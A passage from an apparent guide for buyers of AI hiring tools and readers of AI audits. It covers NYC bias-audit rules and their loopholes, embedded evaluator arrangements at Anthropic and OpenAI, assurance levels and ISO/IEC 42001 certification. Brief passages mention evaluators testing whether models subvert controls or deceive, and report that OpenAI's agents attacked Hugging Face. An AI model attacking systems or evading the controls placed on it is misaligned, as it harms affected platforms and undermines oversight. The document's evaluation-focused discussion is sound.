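Reasonable assurance is the stronger of the two levels, but it doesn't correspond to a fixed detection rate, so a buyer can't tell how many biased tools the auditor would miss. Withholding the method weakens limited assurance more, because a conclusion that "nothing has come to our attention" means little unless the reader knows how hard the auditor looked.

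In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the auditor gives no opinion, and the reader has to decide what the findings mean. For example, if an auditor testing a retailer's tool reports a split of 270 to 230, the retailer might want a larger test before drawing a conclusion, because an unbiased tool would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. Readers can interpret the findings only if the auditor describes the procedures, so a report that withholds them is almost useless.

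Firms outside accounting often use none of these terms, so the reader has to compare the report's wording with the work the firm did. ORCAA stated its main finding in the confident form of an opinion but relied mostly on inquiry, which in accounting would normally support limited assurance at best.

### New York's bias audits

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from screening candidates with such a tool unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. It took effect in July 2023. The main calculation is the impact ratio:

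*impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group*

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor does the calculation for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two.

The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, but does not have to post the full audit. The summary must include the date of the audit, the source and an explanation of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and the ratios. The employer must also post the number of people whose sex or race was unknown and the date it began using the tool.

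New York City's law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though a rejected candidate could still sue under other laws. The audit resembles agreed-upon procedures because the city prescribes the calculation and the auditor need not give an opinion.

The auditor still has plenty of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules let the auditor, or some future standard, determine how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The auditor can pool data from several employers that use the same tool. If there is too little real data for a statistically significant result, the auditor can use test data, but the summary must explain how the test data were produced. The auditor can also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data,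 as long as the summary includes the group's numbers and the reason for the omission.

Using the median can also mislead. Suppose men and women apply in equal numbers, their scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the men's average is a quarter of a standard deviation higher. About 55% of men and 45% of women score above the median, so the women's impact ratio is 0.82. But if the employer interviews only the top 10% of applicants, it takes about 12.2% of the men and 7.8% of the women, a ratio of 0.64. An audit that reported 0.82 would be arithmetically correct and would comply with the law, but it would not describe how the employer uses the tool. The pymetrics audit was better in this respect because it checked the ratio at a range of cut-offs.

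### How ten applications can change the result

Some choices do not appear in the posted summary. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 applicants from group A (50%) and 38 of 100 from group B (38%). Group B's impact ratio is 0.38 ÷ 0.50 = 0.76, below the usual benchmark of 0.8.

Now the auditor, or whoever prepared the data, notices that ten of the rejected applications from group B lacked a required document, and drops them as "incomplete". Group B's rate becomes 38 ÷ 90 = 42.2%, and its ratio rises to 0.84, although the tool's decisions have not changed. The gap between the groups was just significant at the conventional 5% level and now falls well short of it, so an auditor who used a statistical test would also change its conclusion.

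Dropping the ten people may be correct under the city's rules, which define a candidate as someone who has submitted the necessary items in the required format. On that reading, the ten never applied, and the employer can post 90 applicants for group B without mentioning them. If the auditor had instead dropped them because it did not know their race, the employer would have had to post how many it dropped.

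The rule's effect on the ratio depends on how many applications it removes from each group. If 20 of group A's rejected applications were also incomplete and the auditor dropped them, group A's rate would rise to 100 ÷ 180 = 55.6%, and the ratio would return to 0.76. The retailer should therefore ask how many applications the auditor removed from each group and who wrote the rule for removing them. If the tool rejected people for incomplete applications, the auditor may have removed decisions it was supposed to examine.

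When a group is small, its impact ratio can change a lot even if no one leaves anything out. In the city's worked example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, and their impact ratio is 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90.

### What employers have posted

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports an early search for these audits, in which 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13. The others did not necessarily break the law, because employers have wide latitude to decide whether their software falls under it. An employer with no audit may have no covered tool, may have read the definition narrowly or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which. The team calls this problem "null compliance".

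Those reports contained 386 impact ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8, according to Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) in *Auditing the Audits*. In their own larger search, which lasted more than a year, they found 44 reports covering 116 audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The two figures can be consistent, because if 4% of ratios fall below 0.8 and an audit has 20 of them, the chance that at least one does is 56% (1 − 0.96²⁰, if the ratios are independent). One low ratio among many may therefore be noise, so it is worth checking the size of the group before drawing a conclusion.

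The gaps in the reports are more troubling. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the type of job in 62% of the audits, or the date of first use in 86%, though the law requires that date. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's formula because it divides each group's rate by the highest one. About 16% of the reports used test data. In one, the applicants' scores came from a random-number function, and in another, every group had the same selection rate, so neither could show anything about how the tool treats real people.

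Reports can also use data pooled from several employers, which the rules allow. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all about HireVue tools, seemed to share results from the same underlying analysis, and a reader often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing, and sometimes more applicants had missing data than complete data. A reader can calculate how much this could change a group's selection rate. If the tool selected *s* of the group's *n* known applicants, and *x* applicants are unknown, the true rate must lie between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). For example, after the auditor's adjustment, the tool selected 38 of group B's 90 applicants. If another 30 applicants were unknown, group B's true rate could be anywhere from 31.7% to 56.7%.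 With group A's rate held at 50%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.63 to 1.13, so a reader could learn little from the reported 0.84.

These limits are deliberately extreme because they assume that all the unknown applicants belong to one group. On that assumption, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Yet one auditor declared that tools had "passed" when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The team found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool in any respect.

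Auditors have noticed the same weaknesses. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who dealt with the law. Auditors said they had difficulty getting the data they needed. They also worried that the law left enough room for interpretation to let bad actors cherry-pick, and they were among the people best placed to use that loophole. Sixteen interviews can't show how often this happens.

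New York City has done little to enforce Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper, in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", and expects the city to come under pressure to tighten it. According to a newsletter from the Comptroller's office, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city struggled most when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. DCI Consulting, which conducts many of these audits, reports in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises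 Improvements* that the city has promised improvements. Until the city makes them, a relying party should not assume that anyone in government has checked a posted audit.

### Signs of a weak report and what to ask

An auditor can answer nearly all of these questions without revealing its test items or code.

| Part of the report | Sign of weakness | Question for the auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
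| Claim | "Fair", "safe" or "bias-free", with no measure attached | What is the narrowest statement you would sign? |
| Version and date | No version number, or only the date of publication | Which version did you test, and which later changes would make you withdraw the report? |
| Criteria | A pass with no pass mark, or a standard that the vendor wrote | Who chose the criteria, and did anyone change them after you saw results? |
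| Scope | No exclusions | What did you propose to test that the vendor declined? |
| Data | "Representative data", with no source or counts | Who drew the sample, and how many records did you remove from each group, and why? |
| Results | A verdict without group sizes or margins of error | Which result came closest to failing? |
| Cut-off | A test at the median when the client takes the top few | Did you test at the cut-off we will use? |
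| Engagement | An opinion that rests mainly on interviews | Is this reasonable assurance, limited assurance or neither? |
| Follow-up | Fixes listed as complete on the vendor's word | Which fixes did you retest? |

If the retailer has time for only one question, it should ask how many records the auditor started with, how many it used and what happened to the rest. The answer takes only a few numbers, and in the example above it would have revealed the ten missing applications.

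## Checking what the auditor was allowed to see and to publish

The contract between vendor and auditor determines which records the vendor gives the auditor and whether the auditor can publish how many it used. The retailer can't learn that number unless the auditor can publish it, so the contract's terms are worth checking before anyone judges the method.

A good method gives a weak result if the auditor can't see enough. Suppose the vendor has configured its résumé tool differently for each of 40 clients, and four of those configurations are biased. The auditor has a perfect test, but the vendor gives it access to only ten configurations. If the vendor picks the ten at random, there is a 30% chance that they include none of the biased ones. A vendor that knows which four are biased can guarantee this by leaving them out. Whenever all four are missing, the auditor truthfully reports that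 every configuration it tested was fair.

Vendors can make a sound audit misleading by editing the report before they circulate it. In the earlier example of 100 vendors, the careful auditor issued 78 clean reports, 2 of them for biased tools, and failed 22 tools, of which 18 were biased and 4 were sound. Suppose half the vendors in each of these two failed groups delete the finding and circulate the rest of the report. Retailers then see 89 reports that look clean, 11 of which describe a biased tool. The chance that a clean-looking report describes a biased tool has risen from about 3% to about 12%, although the auditor did the same work.

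Few relying parties see these contracts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers of frontier models usually grant access through one-off agreements whose terms the public rarely sees. In the autumn of 2026, two such developers let evaluators work inside their companies, and the developers and evaluators both published some of the terms.

### The White House accord

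On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being his administration's new official term for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

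1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor.

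The accord is voluntary, unlike Illinois's audit mandate. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

The accord had no dates until the six companies agreed on some with the White House in December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to convene its board committee.

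The accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish. Desai adds that it does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by hiring a friendly consultancy to examine one minor control and report in 2028. The report would go to a committee of the company's board, and customers might never see it.

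### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic reasoned that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so outsiders should see it in confidence and publish their evidence and conclusions. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

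Anthropic has given the six members of the METR team company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to a Ukrainian account of the announcement, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories fixed in advance.

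OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The published terms of three of the arrangements compare as follows.

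| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Eleven weeks for the assessment published in November | Six weeks | Four months |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | A handful of models, selected safety tests, transcripts and safety documents | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use |
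| What the company can keep out | Categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information |
| What the evaluator can disclose about limits | Whether it considers a redaction justified | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether redactions affected the conclusions | The conditions and limitations of its work |

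OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its own access "is not comparable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators and was glad that OpenAI had done this voluntarily, but judged that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise.

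### Models, documents and staff

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks, because companies use their models internally long before selling them. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The problem had arisen much earlier in development, so according to Apollo, testing the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo benefits when companies give evaluators access, but its point about timing holds regardless. For the résumé tool, the equivalent mistake would be testing the sales demonstration instead of the version clients run.

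An evaluator can also work from documents. For one earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. This let METR check Anthropic's argument closely, but it would probably have missed any problem that nobody had written down.

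The August 2026 report shows what reading the private version can add. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Readers of the public version could not tell how close the figure was to two, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told them more.

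Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily", because a million documents can be as useless as none. METR held about fifteen interviews during its eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would presumably make employees hesitate to share information that could embarrass the company. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk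 to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

### Time and scope

When OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models in 2025, METR complained that it had been given little time to test them, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that the models would have scored higher with more testing effort. In a test for dangerous abilities, a score that is too low makes the model look safer than it is, so rushed testing tends to favour the developer. The retailer should ask how many days the auditor spent testing and whether it wanted more.

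An evaluator can have complete freedom over how it tests and still have no say over what it tests. OpenAI described its earlier external testing as open-ended work in which outside teams applied their own methods. Transluce can likewise bring some of its own tools and tests to OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access.

The pilot is also limited to assessing OpenAI's internal tests rather than its models. Transluce will examine whether those tests are good at detecting behaviour such as deception. Even if it concludes that they are, a model could still do badly on them.

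### Redaction, delay and bad news

METR published its findings from inside Anthropic on 5 November. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the post. That right is much broader than the narrow categories announced in October, but METR began the work in August, so older terms may have applied. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers speed up.

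METR still disclosed a lot about its method. Its main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny reports that one benchmark index gave a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Results from other reasonable analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

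A commercial auditor with a proprietary method usually hides how it reached its answer. In this case METR was fairly open, and most of what was withheld was the auditee's confidential information. Outsiders were still partly in the same position, because a statistician could criticise METR's analysis but could not repeat it in full. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of the METR arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

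The two evaluators at OpenAI that have described their plans seem likely to be fairly open too. Transluce intends to explain its methods as fully as it can, and will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions about whether models try to subvert the controls on them: whether training encourages it, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. Knowing these questions helps readers notice if the later report leaves one out.

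Transluce's staff will be able to study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, including the model's raw reasoning, but they may publish results only on released models. This restriction could matter more than any single redaction, because if the internal model behaves worse, the public report will not show it. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone besides the company's managers will read them.

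A company may legitimately need to delay publication for a few weeks to fix a security hole before attackers read about it. But a delay with no end date amounts to a veto, so the contract should set a maximum, as the pymetrics auditors did with a 30-day limit. METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared a week after its work there ended.

An auditor's right to publish bad news is more credible once the auditor has used it, as METR has done twice with Anthropic. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". In November METR disagreed with Anthropic again in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"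 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finding it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Those reviews are good evidence that METR can publicly embarrass Anthropic. In both, however, METR accepted that the catastrophic risk was low, though in the first it did so because of other evidence. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an evaluator working on these terms concludes that a model is too dangerous to use.

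A company can easily let an auditor report which requests for access were refused, and doing so makes a report that lists no refusals more informative. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined, so if it lists no refusals, readers can infer that it got what it asked for. If an auditor's contract forbids such disclosures, readers can't tell whether the company refused anything. Even a published list of refusals can miss limits on access, because an auditor may not ask for what it expects the company to refuse.

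### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would show readers how much an auditor took on trust. At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and examines risks across the whole company. At AAL-3, the auditor takes still less on trust, and at AAL-4 it can rule out any deception by the company that would affect the result.

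The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The two highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Auditors need more access at higher levels, which can include the model's internals, records of how the company trained it and allocated computing power, minutes of decisions, and staff interviews.

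By this scale, the Transluce pilot looks like AAL-1. METR had the deeper access that AAL-2 requires, but it investigated only one question, not the whole company. Neither evaluator could rule out that the company it worked with was deceiving it, so the conclusions of both assume that the company told the truth.

Brundage and colleagues argue that many details should stay confidential and that interpreting them takes an expert anyway. Financial auditors already read private records and publish conclusions that outsiders rely on. An AI company could likewise show its most sensitive material on site to a few members of the audit team, who would be bound by a strict non-disclosure agreement. The board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report, and everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. A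 finding would lapse once its assumptions no longer held.

Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, so the paper is partly evaluators' own view of how far people should trust them. Its comparison with accounting also makes evaluators look better than they are, because accountants who audit a company's books work to published standards, and in some countries inspectors can read their working papers. The paper lists most of the AI equivalents as things still to be built.

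### Capture and control of the redactions

Chiodo doubts that evaluators can work inside a company and stay impartial. He told Krywko that they get a badge and a desk, go to Friday drinks and enjoy them, and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

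METR had ties to the AI industry before it had desks at Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, and that METR has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The second point undercuts Anthropic's comparison of the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, because a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

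METR's critical reviews are the best reply to the charge of capture, although a captured evaluator might also criticise a survey while going easy on larger matters. Chiodo's own advice makes capture harder to avoid, because an auditor who needs access to people will get to know them. An evaluator could have one group gather evidence on site and another, which never meets the company's staff, write the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and OpenAI's protocols include some form of them. Changing how evaluators are paid would not help much here, since METR took no payment from Anthropic and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI.

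Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Amodei had written that Anthropic could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards remained wary, and expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

She is probably right, even if companies redact in good faith. The finding that Anthropic's research was speeding up rested on facts that a rival would like to have. A company can remove such facts for a legitimate commercial reason and leave an unwelcome conclusion with little visible support. But if redaction were banned, companies would show evaluators less, and the public would get complete reports based on thin evidence. Those would be more useful than redacted reports based on good evidence only to readers who don't trust the evaluator.

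A contract can reduce the amount of trust required by listing what the company may remove, letting the auditor disclose whether its conclusion depends on the removed material, and giving an outsider the final decision on disputes. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce only partly does the last of these, since disputes go first to OpenAI's staff and executives and then to the foundation's committee.

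A retailer buying résumé software can't negotiate terms like these, but it can ask the auditor to confirm in a signed statement that the vendor refused none of the auditor's requests for access, removed nothing that would change a reader's view of the conclusion, and had no power to stop publication. If the auditor won't confirm all three, the retailer should ask why.

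## Checking accreditation and registration

An auditor can sign such a statement honestly and still be bad at its job. Few retailers can judge an auditor's competence themselves, so they look for credentials such as an accreditation logo or, from 2029, a California registration number. The value of a credential depends on who awarded it and what they examined. Some assessors read an auditor's confidential procedures and watch it work, but there are also agencies that only receive a form and a fee.

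### The chain behind a certificate

Suppose the résumé vendor advertises a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Four kinds of organisation stand behind it:

1. Two international bodies, ISO and the IEC, publish the standard, which lists what a company must do.
2. A certifier, such as BSI, audits the vendor against the standard and issues the certificate.
3. An accreditation body, such as UKAS, checks that the certifier is competent and impartial.
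4. An international association arranges for accreditation bodies to evaluate one another, so that each can recognise the others' decisions.

The association, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, took over on 1 January 2026 from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and its counterpart for laboratories, according to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. UKAS sums up the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere", but Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS (2026), points out that recognition follows only if a country's law refers to the arrangement or the parties to a voluntary scheme agree to it by contract. DAkkS attended the association's April meeting as an observer, and DAkkS's *News Archive* records that it has applied to join. An accreditation body's absence from the association may therefore reflect a legal dispute rather than poor work.

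Each link in the chain has its own standards, and vendors' sales material often runs them together.

| Standard | Who has to meet it | What it would cover in the case of the résumé tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The vendor | Whether the vendor has working procedures for managing AI |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of any management system | Whether the certifier is competent, impartial and consistent |
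| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers that audit against 42001 | Whether the certifier's staff know enough about AI |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Whether a firm that inspects the tool and gives a professional judgment is fit to do so |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Whether a laboratory that measures the tool's bias produces valid results |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Whether a firm that certifies the tool itself is fit to do so |
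| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Whether UKAS and its counterparts assess all these firms properly |

A retailer worried about bias would learn most from a laboratory accredited to test for it. It is more likely to see a 42001 certificate, because accreditation bodies have concentrated on that standard. UKAS listed seven certifiers in its pilot as close to finishing and 12 more as in progress. BSI was the first to succeed, and BSI (2026) announced in March that American and Dutch accreditation bodies had also approved it.

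### What an accreditation assessor sees

Accreditation lets an outsider read procedures that an assurance firm won't publish. UKAS says it reviews documents and records, interviews staff, visits the firm's head office and other key locations, and watches the firm work. ISO/IEC 17011 requires the accreditation body to keep what it learns confidential, so a firm can't easily argue that assessment would give its secrets to competitors.

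Assessors call this observation "witnessing". *The Witnessing of CAB Audits by an Accreditation Body* (2011), guidance from the ISO/IAF Accreditation Auditing Practices Group, explains that the assessor accompanies the certifier's auditors to a client to check that the certifier's procedures work in practice, and especially that it has sent a competent team. A certifier with good manuals might still send a food-safety specialist to audit a machine-learning company, and an assessor who only read the manuals would miss it.

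Under IAF rules, however, assessors see only a sample of locations and personnel. Suppose a certifier employs 60 auditors, 6 of whom are careless, and the assessor watches 4 chosen at random. There is a 65% chance that none of the 4 is careless. Even a careless auditor will probably be more careful when an assessor is watching.

A more basic limitation is that none of these techniques tests whether the certifier can find a fault the assessor already knows about. The assessor can confirm that the team had the right qualifications, followed the procedure and recorded its reasons, but a team can do all that and still reach the wrong conclusion. Testing laboratories face a harder check because accreditation bodies normally expect them to take part in proficiency tests.

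The rules for certifiers of AI management systems also emphasise qualifications. ISO (2025) requires each auditor to have at least four years' full-time experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI, and 24 hours of relevant training. In the previous five years, the auditor must also have spent at least ten days auditing management systems or completed three such audits. The audit team must collectively understand bias, data quality and the client's kind of AI. Until the end of 2027, a team leader can substitute three audits of information-security management for the AI audits otherwise required.

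These are sensible minimums, and some other rules are strict. The certifier can't advise its client on managing AI, carry out the client's internal audits or subcontract the certification work. But a firm could meet all these requirements without knowing what share of serious faults it detects.

Accreditation also covers only the work in its scope. If UKAS has accredited a firm to certify management systems, UKAS's assessors have had no reason to examine the private software the firm uses to test chatbots. The firm can honestly display the UKAS mark on its ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and describe its chatbot test as proprietary, but a hurried customer may assume that the accreditation covers the test.

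### A certificate for management, not for a model

Auditors use ISO/IEC 42001 to check whether a company manages AI in an orderly way. Suppose the résumé vendor has a policy on fairness, measures its tool's impact ratio every quarter and assigns someone to act on the result. In March the ratio is 0.70, meaning the tool shortlists women at 70% of the rate for men. The vendor records this, assesses the risk and schedules a fix for November. An auditor could reasonably find that the management system is working, even though the disparity continues in the meantime.

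The certificate still has some value, because the vendor in this example knows about its problem, and a vendor with no management system might not. An auditor who found that nobody had read the quarterly results could refuse to certify the company. But the certificate is evidence about the company's habits, so the retailer should look elsewhere for evidence about the tool.

To prevent this confusion, ISO requires each certificate to state that it doesn't authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A vendor that puts "ISO 42001 certified AI" on its product page implies something its own certificate disclaims. Esther Mallowah of the accountants' body ICAEW warned of a similar mistake about auditors in *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025). She explained that 42006 applies to one very specific audit and not to all AI assurance, "as can sometimes be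 assumed".

Two vendors with the same certificate may also have shown their auditors very different things. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the vendor will withhold any relevant information, such as source code or raw data, because it is confidential. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that information. If it can't, it must not start until the vendor grants access. If it decides that it can, the vendor can get a certificate even though nobody outside the company has seen its code. The retailer can ask the vendor what it withheld at this stage, and the vendor should have the answer on file.

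Certificates for AI systems themselves are less developed. ISO and the IEC are writing a guide to setting up certification schemes for these systems, ISO/IEC 42007, which ISO lists as a draft. Public comment on the draft ran until 3 November 2026, according to *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body. Firms can already certify AI products under their own schemes, but until there is agreed guidance, the retailer will have to read each scheme's rules.

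### How to verify a certificate

Anyone can print a certificate, and a certifier needs no accreditation to issue one. Checking takes about half an hour.

1. Ask the vendor for the certificate itself, because a logo on a website has no number, date or scope. Note the legal names of the vendor and the certifier, the standard, the scope and the expiry date.
2. Find out who accredited the certifier. Some private schemes accredit their own auditors, as AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, does. That may be a reasonable arrangement, but it isn't the same as approval by a national accreditation body.
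3. Look the certifier up on the accreditation body's own website. According to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, its category pages show which organisations it has accredited for 42001.
4. Open the certifier's schedule of accreditation, the document that sets out its scope, and look for the standard and the office that did the work.
5. Ask the certifier whether the certificate is still valid, using contact details from the schedule.
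6. Compare the certificate's scope with the product on sale. "Development of customer-service software at the Leeds office" does not cover a résumé tool built in Austin.
7. Ask the vendor for its statement of applicability, which lists the controls in the standard that the vendor has adopted or excluded. The certificate must give the version on which the certifier relied.

Most people go wrong at the fourth step, because they know certifiers' names better than their scopes. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for BSI runs to 34 pages and was on its 191st issue by April. It lists BSI's offices in a grid, where Dubai has many ticks, while Reston in Virginia and Ho Chi Minh City have one each. "BSI has UKAS accreditation" is therefore true but incomplete, because the scope differs between offices.

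Typing in the accreditation body's web address is safer than following a link from the vendor. Fraudsters copied CertSearch, the IAF's global database of certificates, so closely that the fake was almost indistinguishable from the original, according to DAkkS's *Warning*. DAkkS has an interest in publicizing the fraud, because it promotes its own tamper-proof digital symbol as an alternative to such databases. IAF (2025) has also agreed in principle to transfer CertSearch to the new international association. A certificate missing from the database may still be genuine, so a retailer that can't find one there should ask the certifier.

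### The UK's three routes

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government compared three ways to raise the quality of AI auditors, which differ in whether approval is given to a person, a method or a firm.

| Route | What it vouches for | The government's view in 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professional certification or registration | An individual's skills and conduct | Most promising in the near term | A code of ethics and a skills framework are in preparation |
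| Process certification | A particular procedure, such as a bias audit | Promising, but too early | Still a longer-term option |
| Accreditation | A firm's competence and impartiality | Promising, but too few standards to accredit against | Available for certifying companies against 42001 |

Process certification would do the most to help people who rely on a secret method, because an outsider would examine the method itself. The UK government gave several reasons for waiting. Auditors often combine several procedures to suit each client, so clients might learn little about a whole audit from a certificate for one procedure. Certification is also slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an older scheme for security products, it took six months to a year on average, and the cost deterred many firms. A certified auditor might also hesitate to improve its procedure if it had to apply again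 afterwards. People could also take a certificate to mean that experts agree on how to audit AI, when they don't.

The last reason is the most persuasive. A certifier that approved one way of measuring bias in 2025 would have chosen it from dozens, with little evidence about which found the most faults. The argument about cost is weaker for the relying party, because an auditor that can't afford an outside check of its method still expects customers to rely on that method.

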